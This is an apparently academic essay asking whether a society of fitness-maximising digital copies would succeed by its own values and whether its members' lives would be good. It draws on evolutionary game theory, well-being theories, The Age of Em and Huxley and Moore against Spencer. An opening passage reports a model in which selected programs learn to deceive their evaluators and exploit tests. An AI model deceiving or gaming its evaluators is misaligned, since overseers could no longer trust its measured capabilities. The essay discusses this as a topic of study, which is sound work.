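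Such a population, however, maximises whatever attracts resources. Harris considers a case in which humans reward programs for real capability and, unintentionally, for skill at deceiving their evaluators. If the two qualities evolve independently and add up to total fitness, the locked population ends up with the highest reachable level of both. The programs have then done very well by the standard of fitness, partly by deceiving their evaluators as thoroughly as they can. Harris suggests that objective tests might reduce the selection for deceiving people, though programs could still find ways to exploit the tests.

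Harris leaves out strategic interaction between lineages, which is a large omission for step 2. Members of the imagined society compete for the same hardware, so the success of one depends on what the others do.

Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four things people might mean by saying that selection maximises fitness. The first is that the population's average fitness is as high as possible wherever evolution comes to rest, and the second is only that selection pushes the average upwards. The third is that each individual is doing the best it can for its own fitness when evolution comes to rest, and the fourth is that selection pushes individuals towards doing so. In *Fitness Maximization* (2017), Birch argues that none of the four entails any other. In particular, a population of perfect individual maximisers need not have high average fitness.

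The biologist Alan Grafen has done most to defend the idea that we can treat organisms as agents trying to maximise their own fitness. His Formal Darwinism project aims to connect the mathematics of gene frequencies with that of optimal choice. Birch doubts that these connections establish any biologically significant maximisation principle. Researchers had looked for maximisation of inclusive fitness in earlier models and failed to find it. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, show that organisms in those models do maximise it, provided that phenotypes mix probabilistically.

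The philosopher Samir Okasha has tried to interpret Fisher's theorem for populations in which genes interact. On one reading, the theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness, calculated as if each gene's average effect stayed the same. Okasha suggests that this part is the change due to selection in a constant environment. Birch objects that where genes interact, or where a type's fitness depends on how common it is, selection alters the environment that Okasha wants to hold constant.

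Sexual reproduction causes some of these difficulties because it breaks up successful combinations of genes. Beings that copied themselves exactly would avoid those difficulties, but each one's fitness would still depend on how common its rivals' strategies are.

### Each member has a ranking of its own

If each fitness maximiser cares about its own line, they all have the same kind of aim but can't all achieve it, just as two parents can't both have their own child come top of the same class. One maximiser would most prefer a world filled entirely with its own copies, and its neighbour would rank that world near the bottom.

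This makes it hard to say what would count as the society doing well by its members' values. Separate lines of fitness maximisers share no preference about how their society should be, whereas two people who love music for everyone's sake can agree that a world with concerts is better than one without. A member might accept the present rules because it can't change them, but it would rewrite them in its own favour as soon as it could. To judge the society as a whole, we have to combine the members' scores somehow, for example by averaging them or by looking for changes that every member would welcome.

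Suppose they want relative fitness, as Hanson's phrase "relative to rivals" suggests. The society's average score is then always 1, so no change can raise or lower it. Every family's score would stay the same if a fire destroyed half of each family's hardware, or if a rule made everyone spend every evening at a concert. The drab society with no music is therefore no better by this standard than one in which everybody plays the violin for the same number of hours.

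Aiming for relative fitness can also give families a reason to harm their rivals. If there are only two families and each is about to leave two copies, each has a relative fitness of 1. If one family destroys one of the other's copies, the average falls to 1.5 and its own relative fitness rises to 1.33, even though it has no more copies than before. In a large population, harming a single rival hardly affects the average, so a fitness maximiser would seldom gain enough to justify the effort.

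Members who care about the long-run growth of their share could gain together in one way, by pooling the risks that make their relative fitness swing between generations. A line with a relative fitness of 1.5 in one generation and 0.5 in the next ends up with three quarters of its original share, even though its relative fitness averages 1. Pooling would help all the families exposed to such swings. But since the members' relative fitnesses average 1, their geometric growth cannot average more than 1. The best result they can all have is for their shares to stay constant.

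If the members want absolute fitness, they can gain or lose together, and competition can leave all of them worse off. The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two individuals compete for a prize worth two extra offspring. Two Doves share it and get 1 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything, so it gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks fight, and the loser is injured and has four fewer offspring. Each Hawk has an even chance of winning, so on average it gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

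If a fraction *p* of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's expected payoff is 2 − 3*p* and a Dove's is 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half, and everyone then expects 0.5. If all were Doves, everyone would get 1, but a lone Hawk among Doves gets 2, so Hawks spread. The average payoff is 1 − 2*p*², which falls as the Hawks' share grows, even while Hawks are doing better than Doves.

Each member of the half-and-half population is doing as well as it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Birch writes that average fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium and is sometimes at its minimum. In the Hawk–Dove game, a society of perfect maximisers of absolute fitness gets half of what it could have had, and its members can recognise this shortfall by their own standard.

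Once the world is full, competition can be wasteful without lowering the average number of surviving offspring. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe an asexual population in which the young either stay in their home group or travel to another, and some die on the way. Suppose half the young leave and 40% of those die. A fifth of all the young die, so each survivor faces less competition and can expect to fill 1.25 places. Those who stay therefore have a fitness of 1.25, those who leave have 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, and the average is 1. The average would be 1 for any rate of travel and any risk of death, unless all the young died.

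The same would apply to the toiling copies once their hardware ran out. If they fought over it and broke some, the survivors would soon be replacing themselves one for one again, but the world would have room for fewer of them. A member who wanted many living copies would have reason to regret the fighting, while one who looked only at the average number of replacements per copy would see no difference.

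### Most lines die out

In a population of constant size, members of equal ability can have very different results. Suppose each member of an asexual population leaves one surviving copy on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events tend to produce. About 37% leave no copies, 37% leave one, 18% leave two and 8% leave three or more.

A founder's line dies out within *n* + 1 generations if the lines of all its copies die out within *n*. If *qₙ* is the probability that a line has died out by generation *n*, then *qₙ₊₁ = e^(qₙ − 1)*, with *q₀* = 0. About 63% of lines survive the first generation and 16% survive ten. Just under 2% survive a hundred, so about 19 of 1,000 founders would still have living descendants, around fifty each. If minds can copy themselves the day after they start work, a hundred generations might take little more than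 three months.

Differences in ability make the outcome even more lopsided. In Harris's model, a descendant's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's. When all the exponents are well defined, any branch whose exponent has fallen below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. If only one program in each generation has the highest exponent, almost everyone far enough in the future descends from that program. A member of any other line could regard this as a failure that wasn't due to luck.

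When a founder's line dies out through bad luck, the defender of step 2 has a good reply. Someone who takes a favourable bet and loses has not necessarily chosen badly, and a being that wants the highest expected number of descendants is ranking bets. Each of the 1,000 founders could expect one descendant after a hundred generations, because a 2% chance of about fifty descendants averages out to one. Even a founder whose line ended on the first day had started with the prospects it cared about, and they were the same as every other founder's.

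The reply shows that the society need not have failed, but not that it has done well. In a population of constant size, the average expected number of descendants is 1 whether the members work or rest. If they want their lines to last, about 98% of the founders will be disappointed. The society could have prevented this with a rule that every member make exactly one copy. Without accidents, the population would stay the same size and every line would survive. The society would have to enforce the rule, since a member who secretly made two copies would double its line.

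### Clones and relatives

The trouble so far comes largely from members wanting different things, which might not be true of clones. If a mind values every copy of its own type equally, a million of its copies can agree about what would be best, so their society has a single ranking of outcomes.

Hamilton's rule gives the biological version of this point. Selection favours an act that costs the actor *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* offspring when

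*rb > c*

where *r* is their relatedness. It is 1 for clones, one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. For clones the rule becomes *b > c*, so any sacrifice is worthwhile if it increases the total number of offspring. For unrelated members *r* is zero, and no sacrifice is.

Wild and West consider a queen and a worker who could swap roles. If whoever breeds produces *f* offspring, a worker who became the breeder would gain *f* but lose the *rf* she gets from helping, and the queen would lose as much as the worker's net gain. If they are sisters with a relatedness (*r*) of one half, that amount is *f*/2, which gives them a reason to fight over who breeds. If they are clones, it is zero, and neither has a reason to care which of them breeds.

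Relatives can also avoid part of the loss in the Hawk–Dove game. Suppose the players only meet full siblings and value a sibling's payoff half as much as their own. The proportion of Hawks then settles at one sixth instead of one half, and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.94. Among clones there are no Hawks, and everyone gets 1.

According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen have argued that a group can act as one purposive unit when competition within it is negligible and its members' inclusive-fitness interests coincide. Such a group would be the clearest example of a society that could succeed by its own standard. A reader of Hanson's first post on Overcoming Bias imagines similar groups that suppress individual reproduction and last for cosmic timescales.

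But relatives who live together also compete for room. In one of Wild and West's models, reducing the mixing between groups raises relatedness but makes cooperation harder, because helping one relative comes partly at the expense of others. In their travelling population, the same competition drives the young away from home. If nobody else is leaving, selection favours leaving whenever the relatedness between group members is greater than the risk of dying on the way, since each departure makes room for a relative. When relatedness is high, selection can therefore favour leaving even if many of the young die.

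Researchers also disagree about how to count help between relatives. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions propose a measure called folk inclusive fitness, which counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to others' help, as well as its effects on relatives. Wild and West object that this counts some offspring twice. Suppose a trait makes full siblings help one another, and each helper gives up two offspring and adds three in total to its siblings' output. The folk measure shows a gain of one offspring per helper, because it counts the benefit for both the giver and the receiver. But selection works against the trait, because full siblings are related by one half, and half of three is less than two.

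Fromhage and Jennions try to correct for this by asking how an individual's score would change if it alone stopped helping. Wild and West accept that this can give the right predictions, but say it does so because two errors cancel out. They add that individuals can maximise a quantity only if they control it. This matters for anyone who deliberately pursues fitness, because nobody controls the help that others give. Members of the society could still care about their folk scores, but if they added those scores together to see how the society was doing, they would count some children more than once.

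Clones face a further problem when they start to improve themselves. If one of them edits its code to work faster, the others have to decide whether its copies still count as theirs. Under a strict standard, every edit would start a rival line. A looser standard would delay conflict, but the clones would agree less about what they are all trying to preserve. Two clans of clones would also be rivals, so the clans would lack a shared ranking too.

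### Treaties between rivals

Members who aren't related might still cooperate because they are clever enough to enforce an agreement. The animals in the Hawk–Dove game are stuck because they can't make binding promises. Agents who understood the game could sign a treaty to behave as Doves and fine anyone who broke it. A Hawk's advantage over a Dove is 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so if every offender were fined slightly more than 1, Dove would be the better choice no matter what the others did. If the authorities caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to be above 2. As long as enforcement reduced each member's payoff by less than 0.5, they would all be better off than in the half-and-half population.

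One of Hanson's readers, commenting on Overcoming Bias, expects evolution to favour this kind of arrangement in the long run. The reader argues that lasting success depends on being able to reinvest one's gains, so the winners would be those who built stable systems of cooperation that cheats couldn't easily take over. Another reader points out that a group that cares less about having descendants could outbreed a more single-minded group if it is much better at getting what it wants.

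Fitness maximisers would face the same obstacles to enforcing treaties as anyone else, but they would have an additional problem if their aims were relative. A treaty that gives everyone 1 copy instead of 0.5 appeals to members who want more copies. It does nothing for the average member who wants more copies than its rivals, because that member's relative fitness is 1 either way. Any member who expected to gain relative fitness from the treaty would have to find partners who were willing to lose it or had misjudged their prospects. The main exception is a treaty that protects everyone's share against large swings, which only members who care about the long run would value.

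### When would they have succeeded?

The society would be bad by its own standard if its members wanted as many copies of their own lines as possible but fought each other with resources they could have turned into copies. It would also be bad if they wanted their lines to last but left survival to chance. In both cases, they could describe a society with the same technology and values in which all of them had better prospects. The argument's claim that the inhabitants would approve of their world would then be false, or would mean only that none of them could see a way to change it alone.

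If the members wanted relative fitness, their society as a whole would be neither good nor bad by their standard, because average relative fitness would be the same under any arrangement, including ones we would find far more pleasant. Each member would still judge its own position. The same holds in a permanently full world if members want the highest expected number of replacements.

For the society to be good by its own standard, its members would need either a common aim, as clones might have, or absolute aims and treaties that prevented waste. They would also need to make nearly as many copies as their resources allowed. Meeting these conditions would make step 2 true, whether or not it was good for the individual members.

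These are mostly conditions in which competition within the society has ended or its members have brought it under control. Yet it would take a very long period of competition to produce beings who want only fitness. Both requirements can be met if one clan of clones defeats all the others and has no rivals left. Its members could then agree that the outcome was good, partly because those who would have ranked it differently had left no descendants.

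## Would their lives be good for them?

The members of a clan of clones that had beaten all its rivals might agree that their world was a complete success, even though none of them had a good life. Well-being is how good a life is for the one who lives it, and people often give some of it up for things they value more. A soldier may die for a cause that later triumphs. He got what he most wanted, but few of us would say that dying was good for him.

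Suppose a worker in the society of copies checks accounts for twenty-two hours a day and spends the other two on maintenance, because without maintenance it makes mistakes. It does this for three years and spends all its earnings on hardware for its copies. Then the cooling fails in a building where a hundred of them run. The worker can save them by giving up its own machine, which will erase it. It does so at once, and all hundred survive. The worker only ever wanted fitness, and by its own ranking its life could hardly have gone better.

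### Is anybody there?

If the worker isn't conscious, there may be nobody for whom its life could go well or badly. This is the problem with Bostrom's future of outsourced minds, where wealth is plentiful but there is "nobody there to benefit from it". Bostrom argues that neither complexity nor intelligence is enough to make something's welfare matter. Multinational companies are very complex, but we generally assume they have no consciousness beyond that of the people in them, and we close them down without remorse when they serve no one. Similarly, a neurosurgeon harms nobody by removing a diseased module from a brain if the rest then works better. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, provided it is conscious.

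Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is not certain that a mind on silicon would be conscious. We have no scientific theory of consciousness, and Kent can imagine a theory in which consciousness depends on a brain's material as well as its organisation. A perfect emulation of a human brain might then behave exactly as we do and feel nothing. He writes that such emulations "presumably have no ethical weight".

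Some philosophers would disagree, because if well-being consists in getting what one wants, and an unconscious system can want things, perhaps its life can go well without any feeling. But a thermostat keeps a room at its setting, and nobody thinks it benefits from doing so. These philosophers would therefore have to explain what a real desire requires and why it doesn't require consciousness.

If the society's members were unconscious, none of them would suffer or have a complaint. Their approval of their world would also matter much less, since nobody would feel it. The objection to such a world would be that conscious beings could have used the same resources to live well. Someone who expected the conscious workers to be miserable might even prefer the unconscious society.

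### Three theories of well-being

Suppose the worker is conscious. The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and they lead to very different conclusions about how good the worker's life is for it.

On hedonism, a life is good for someone to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. Saving the hundred copies does almost nothing for the worker, since it has no experiences after the erasure. How good its life was depends on how some 24,000 hours of checking accounts felt.

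Desire theories look more promising for the defender of the fitness maximisers. On the simplest version, anything that satisfies a person's desires makes that person's life go better, so the worker's life went very well. Philosophers usually present Parfit's objection as a story about talking to a stranger on a train. The stranger has a disease that seems fatal, and you come to want very much for them to recover. They later do, but you never meet again or hear of the recovery. It satisfies your desire, but it is hard to believe that it makes your life any better.

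For this reason desire theorists usually count only desires about one's own life, and the worker's ruling desire may not be one of them. The worker wants there to be many copies, and that desire would have been satisfied just as well if an engineer it had never heard of had repaired the cooling.

Mark Overvold reached a similar restriction by thinking about self-sacrifice. If getting what we most want is always best for us, then a well-informed woman who willingly dies for her children sacrifices nothing. Overvold found this unacceptable, so he proposed counting a desire only if its object requires the person to exist at the time it occurs. The worker's desire for its copies to survive after it is erased fails this test.

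The defender can answer with another of Parfit's examples. An exile has tried to bring up his children well and can no longer find out what happens to them. Partly because of his mistakes as a parent, one child's education leaves him unemployable, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. Parfit allows that a theory restricted to desires about one's own life can count this as bad for the exile, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. By the same reasoning, the worker was a very successful parent, so its life went well.

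Whether the comparison holds depends on which kind of fitness the worker wants. A being that wants absolute fitness cares how many copies survive, regardless of who saved them. But Hamilton's inclusive fitness excludes the offspring an individual has because others helped it, and counts the effects of its own behaviour on relatives. A being that wanted inclusive fitness would therefore have a desire about what it did with its life, much as the exile had. So the biologists' disagreement over how to count offspring affects whether the worker benefited from its success.

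On objective-list theories, some things are good for us whether or not we want them. Bostrom lists activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning, including humour, love, dancing, philosophy, scientific discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. He adds that we enjoy these for their own sake, whereas the worker valued nothing for its own sake except reproduction. Many objective-list theories also count knowledge and achievement as goods, so the worker would get some credit for its skill and for finishing a hard task, but its life would still rate far below most human lives.

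One could object to this verdict because the list reflects what we value. Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware of the facts. No amount of information would make a concert attractive to the worker. A list theorist might reply that someone who has lost all interest in friends through depression is still missing something good. But we know that the depressed person could recover and be glad of the friends, while the worker has no condition to recover from.

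### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The hedonist needs to know how selection would affect the worker's feelings. The economists Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for comparing actions. Their example is a forager deciding where to look for fruit. Evolution can't settle in advance which tree the forager should climb, but it can make a large haul feel good and leave the choice to the forager, who can see the trees. They represent evolution as a designer choosing how happiness should depend on the haul, and they say that the designer is a metaphor.

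The design has to work within two limits. Happiness has a highest and a lowest level, which they label 1 and 0, and the forager can't tell two plans apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Suppose that hauls range from 0 to 100 baskets and that one plan yields 50 on average and another yields 51. If happiness rises steadily over the whole range, the better plan offers only 0.01 more of it, which the forager may not notice. The best design puts all of the change in happiness where it helps with the decision. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, happiness becomes a single step:

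*V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and 0 if y < ŷ*

Here *y* is the haul and *ŷ* is the average haul from the best available plan. With the step at 51 baskets, and luck on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the better plan gives happiness half the time and the worse one about 42% of the time. That difference is eight times as large as before. But even a forager who always chooses the best plan is at the bottom of the scale half the time.

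The step has to move when conditions change, or every haul in a good year would feel equally wonderful and the forager would learn nothing. If this period's conditions carry over into the next, and neighbours share some of the same luck, Rayo and Becker find that the best reference point can be

*ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁*

where *ȳ* is the average haul among the neighbours. Suppose that everyone gathered 10 baskets last week. This week the forager gathers 12, but the average rises to 13. The reference point is 10 + 13 − 10 = 13, so the forager is unhappy in spite of having more fruit. If nothing changes the week after, the reference point falls to 12 and the forager is content again, having got used both to its own haul and to its neighbours' success. In their examples expected happiness is the same in every period, however much the forager gathered before.

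This helps the defender of the society a little, since poverty alone would not make beings with such feelings miserable. But a clan that had conquered the world would soon feel about as good as it had during the war, so success would not make its members happy either.

Adapting in this way can look like an error, because happiness no longer reflects how good one's circumstances are. Gregory defends adaptation against this charge in *Take in Your Hen*. If his defence works, a worker that felt no worse for being poor was not necessarily misjudging its life. To a hedonist, it doesn't matter whether adaptation is an error, since a pleasure counts whether or not it fits the circumstances.

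The model doesn't specify what the bottom of the scale feels like. Happiness could rank the forager's plans whether it ran from agony to relief or from mild pleasure to delight. The labels 0 and 1 mark only the ends of the range, so we can't infer from the step function whether the worker's 24,000 hours were good or bad on balance.

A fitness maximiser may also not need happiness. The forager pursues happiness and reproduces as a result, whereas the worker compares plans by how many copies it expects each to produce. Rayo and Becker note that, in some versions of the model, a forager who understood its own habits might gain by making less effort today so as to enjoy tomorrow's haul more. A maximiser would not be tempted to do this, because it doesn't want to be happy. Its feelings might therefore fade under selection, or remain as quick estimates for when it has no time to calculate.

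### Does suffering outweigh enjoyment?

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. His subject was wild animals, most of which die before they can breed. Suppose that *n* animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds, with *n* greater than 1. Selection attaches an amount of enjoyment *E* to success and an amount of suffering *S* to failure, because the gap between them motivates the animal. Both use up resources, *C_E* and *C_S*, and each extra unit of resources buys less feeling than the last. The widest gap for a given total cost satisfies

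*n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)*

where the primes mean the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would buy. Suffering happens *n* times as often as enjoyment, so it costs *n* times as much to provide, and selection makes each instance milder. Ng thought that this could not make up for the larger number of failures, and that total suffering *nS* would still exceed *E*.

Twenty-four years later, Ng helped correct the argument. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the conclusion does not follow from diminishing returns alone. In their counterexample, feeling equals the cost raised to the power of three quarters. If ten animals fail for each success, enjoyment is then 1,000 times as intense as suffering, and total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering. With a power of one half, the totals are equal, and with one quarter, total suffering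 is more than four times total enjoyment. Suffering is certain to exceed enjoyment if the square of the function relating feeling to cost also has diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether it does.

Groff and Ng suppose that feeling grows with the logarithm of resources, as perception often seems to. For example, a 10-centimetre line is as easy to tell from an 11-centimetre one as a 100-centimetre line is from a 110-centimetre one. They write feeling as ln(*αC* + 1), where *C* is the amount of resources and *α* sets how strongly each unit affects feeling, and give each animal an average budget *M*. The balance of enjoyment and suffering depends on both *n* and *αM*. If *αM* is 1.2, enjoyment slightly outweighs suffering when two animals fail for each success, but suffering outweighs enjoyment when a hundred fail. If *αM* is 1.0, enjoyment outweighs suffering in both cases. Larger budgets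 shift the balance towards suffering, from which they tentatively conclude that creatures with more intense experiences may fare worse.

In his blog post *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* (Freitas-Groff 2019), Groff points out that many writers had relied on Ng's result, often through several sources that all cite it. He adds that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates.

The worker's society may not meet Ng's starting condition. If the number of copies follows the Poisson pattern, most members leave at least one copy, and there are only about 0.6 failures for every success. A firm that made a thousand trial versions of each worker and deleted all but the best would meet it.

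The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* gives several reasons to doubt that selection would make failure nearly painless if it were common enough. Most baby sea turtles die young, but the survivors may need their limbs for fifty years or more, so they benefit from a strong dislike of injury. The babies that birds eat have the same nervous system. Hunger also can't fade just because it is constant, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. A worker's fear of falling behind its rivals might similarly serve to keep its attention on the accounts, in which case three years would not dull it.

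The essay also argues that selection tolerates chronic pain but removes chronic bliss, because an animal in constant pain can often still breed, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what keeps it alive. This argument is strong for animals that act on their feelings but weaker for a being that wants only fitness. The worker never checked accounts in order to feel better, so it would go on checking them in bliss, or in agony as long as the agony didn't cause mistakes.

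Selection might then have little influence on how such a being felt. Assadi mentions both more joy in work and more fear of underperforming as traits that competition might favour in digital minds. Perhaps selection would favour whichever used less energy. Carl Shulman asked in a 2012 blog post whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. He suggested that pain may seem stronger in animals because an injury can destroy their reproductive prospects in seconds, while hardly anything can improve them as fast. If so, the difference comes from animals' history and gives no reason to think that a given amount of computation could produce more pain than pleasure. Groff himself agreed, in a comment that the forum essay quotes, that arguments like the one from the equations deserve "relatively low epistemic weight".

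### The dispute over *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) defends lives rather like the worker's. He expects companies to emulate the brains of a few hundred exceptionally productive people and copy these emulations, or "ems", until wages fall to the cost of running one more. Ems work for most of their waking hours, and many are copies that split off, work for a few hours and then end.

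Hanson thinks such lives would be worth living. Most of our ancestors were poor and worked hard, but generally seem to have valued their lives. Poverty would be easier for ems, since a simulated body need never be hungry or ill and a pleasant simulated view costs very little. He compares the end of a short-lived copy to forgetting an evening at a party, because an almost identical em carries on.

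Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, doubts that a simulated brain would feel anything. He also asked why, if ems did have feelings, their owners wouldn't use pain to make them work harder. Hanson can reply that fear is a poor way to get skilled work, and that contented workers are often productive. Both may be right about different jobs. In his review, Scott Alexander worried that ems wouldn't stay as human as Hanson imagined. If a small edit made an em care less about its family and more about its work, the edited version would win contracts, and competition would then favour further edits.

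Alexander's edits might end in roughly the fitness maximiser, and by that point Hanson's argument from our ancestors is much weaker. Poor farmers had songs, feasts and children they loved, which may have made the hard work worth putting up with. Their wish to stay alive is also weak evidence that their lives were good, since selection would favour that wish even in creatures with quite miserable lives. The worker didn't even have that wish, and gave up its machine without regret.

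### Wants that fit the circumstances

People often distrust the contentment of those who have had few choices. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person's wants shrink to fit what is available without their choosing or noticing it. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less. If people are indifferent to something only because they couldn't have it, their indifference is a poor reason for keeping it from them.

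Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applies the idea to poverty and oppression. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then asked for better conditions, so their earlier silence had not shown that they were well off.

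The worker's case is different because it has only one want and no hidden ones. The women had needs that their circumstances frustrated, and their opinions changed when they learned more. The fox would eat the grapes if they fell at his feet. If someone gave the worker a free concert ticket and a week's paid leave, it would sell the ticket and work a second job during the leave.

The analogy fits some of the worker's ancestors much better. Bostrom suggests that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by losing or permanently suppressing their love of art and play. An upload that deleted its love of music to avoid bankruptcy would have lost something it had cared about. We could object on its behalf even if it told us an hour later that it had no regrets.

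Someone might extend the analogy to a surgeon who alters a human embryo so that the child will never want friends. Most of us would think the child had lost something, even though it never wanted friends. We are comparing the child with the person it would otherwise have become. The worker had no such alternative, because a mind designed to love music would have been a different mind. Any complaint would be about which beings someone should create, and it wouldn't be the worker's own.

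This gives the defender little support. Parfit imagines offering someone an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and there will always be plenty of doses. The drug would create thousands of strong desires and every one would be satisfied, but hardly anybody would accept the offer as a way of improving their life. Being made to want something and then getting it is not obviously a benefit. The worker's contentment shows that nobody has thwarted it, but not that its life went well.

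### Does another identical copy add anything?

The worker's ranking counts every copy. Kent uses a thought experiment to examine whether another copy adds as much well-being to the world as the first. Alice is twenty-one and has a fatal disease that has left her brain intact. We can scan her brain and let her live out a full, worthwhile life as an emulation. We can run that life many times, identical in every detail, or we can run the lives of many different people once each. The runs have no contact with one another or with the outside world. Copying Alice is cheaper than scanning more people, so if every run is equally valuable, we should use all our computers to run copies of her life.

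Kent finds that hard to accept. One view, which he calls replication futility, is that the second run adds nothing, either because it is a worthless repetition or because it isn't a separate life at all. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it may not matter how many times the processing takes place. It is also unclear how to count the runs, since one could mentally split every wire in a computer lengthwise and call the result two computers. The weaker view, replication inferiority, is that repeated runs are worth less than the same number of different lives. Kent says he would feel muted gratitude at best if someone who had promised him an extra year of life then promised to repeat that year exactly.

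The copies in the society are not exact repetitions, because they check different accounts. But suppose two of Alice's lives differ only in the shade of one patch of colour for a moment. Kent argues that so small a difference can't turn a worthless repetition into a second valuable life, so if exact repetitions add little, near-repetitions must too. He applies this to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. If the barely worthwhile lives are all drab in much the same way, adding more of them may not help. The society of copies could then be a great success by its members' standard, because it is vast, and still contain little more of value than the life of one worker.

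Kent warns against using such reasoning to rank people alive today. He thinks we should treat their lives as different enough that the problem doesn't arise.

How bad the erasure was for the worker also depends on its copies. Parfit argues that if a machine destroyed a person and built two exact replicas, this would be about as good for the person as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone continues the person's memories, intentions and character. If one of the hundred copies split from the worker that morning, nearly everything in the worker's mind survives except a few hours of memories. If the most recent copy split off three years ago, the erasure is much more like a death.

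Replication futility implies that torturing a million identical minds would be no worse than torturing one. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argued against the view that identical brains share a single experience. On that view, we could never increase or reduce the amount of suffering if the universe is large enough that every possible experience is already happening somewhere. If he is right that two identical brains have twice as much experience as one, the size of the society matters, because each copy adds to the total whatever was good or bad about those 24,000 hours.

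## Does evolutionary success make values better?

A defender of the society of copies could admit that its workers have poor lives but still defend its values because the beings who held them won. Beings who wanted only descendants outcompeted beings who loved music. If winning makes the winners' values better, then the members' point of view takes priority over that of a visitor who misses the concerts, because the visitor holds values that lost.

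Anyone who argues that evolutionary success makes values better can no longer say that no point of view is better than any other. The idea is much older than the prospect of digital minds. Victorian writers drew moral lessons from evolution, and the best-known replies to them are more than a century old.

### Spencer on the evolution of conduct

The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought moral rules were losing the authority religion had given them, and he wanted to base them on science instead. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and he compares animals by how well they make the adjustment. A cod has to spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant does better because it can detect food from far off and defend itself with its tusks, and it lives much longer. Spencer measures this progress by the quantity of life, which is its length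 multiplied by its breadth. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but its life has less breadth because it is far less active.

Spencer argues that conduct can't develop fully while creatures live by thwarting one another. A hawk raises its chicks by killing small birds, which then can't raise their own. He concludes that conduct can reach its limit only in permanently peaceful societies, and that it develops further when their members help one another. He says that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative.

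Spencer admired a full and peaceful life and expected evolution to lead to it, so his view is hard to use in defence of the fitness maximisers. He would place families of copies that fought over hardware at a low stage of development. A peaceful clan of clones would rank higher, but a worker that spends twenty-two hours a day checking accounts has a life with very little breadth, however many copies it leaves.

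### Huxley's reply

The biologist T. H. Huxley began arguing with Spencer in print in 1871, according to *Jungle versus Garden*. Spencer held that because no government interferes with competition in nature, none should interfere with competition among people. Huxley's fullest answer was a lecture at Oxford, *Evolution and Ethics* (1893).

Huxley accepts that our moral feelings evolved, but he points out that our immoral feelings evolved too, so the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Explaining how both arose gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, he says, we may someday understand how our sense of beauty evolved, but that won't make us any more or less convinced that one thing is beautiful and another ugly.

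He also blames the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which creatures are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew much hotter, only tropical creatures might survive in the Thames valley. If it froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, but the cold would not have made lichens better than oaks.

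Huxley argues that a society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process" instead of imitating it. He exaggerates when he says that goodness is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. Hamilton's rule shows how selection can favour sacrifice for relatives, and treaties can make cooperation advantageous even among strangers. But his argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because if selection sometimes favours kindness and sometimes cruelty, we still can't tell which is better from which one it favours.

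A week after the lecture, The Spectator, in *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces*, heartily agreed that nature sets no moral example, but complained that Huxley had not made his own ethical assumptions fully clear. The complaint was reasonable, because Huxley's arguments take away one reason for accepting the fitness maximisers' values without giving any reason to accept ours.

### What Moore's argument shows

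Ten years later the philosopher G. E. Moore made the logical point more exactly in *Principia Ethica*. If "good" simply meant "favoured by evolution", asking whether something that evolution favours is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But someone who understands all the words can still wonder whether what evolution favours is good, so Moore concluded that the two expressions don't mean the same. He called it the naturalistic fallacy to identify goodness with a natural property such as being pleasant or being more evolved.

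In the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore (1903) applies this to Spencer. Spencer argues that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claims to have shown that they have ethical sanction. He leaves out the step from "more evolved" to "better", apparently without noticing that he needs it. Moore adds that Darwin's theory concerns only the fittest to survive. People had taken the survival of supposedly higher races over the North American Indians as evidence of superiority, but Moore thought it showed only that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

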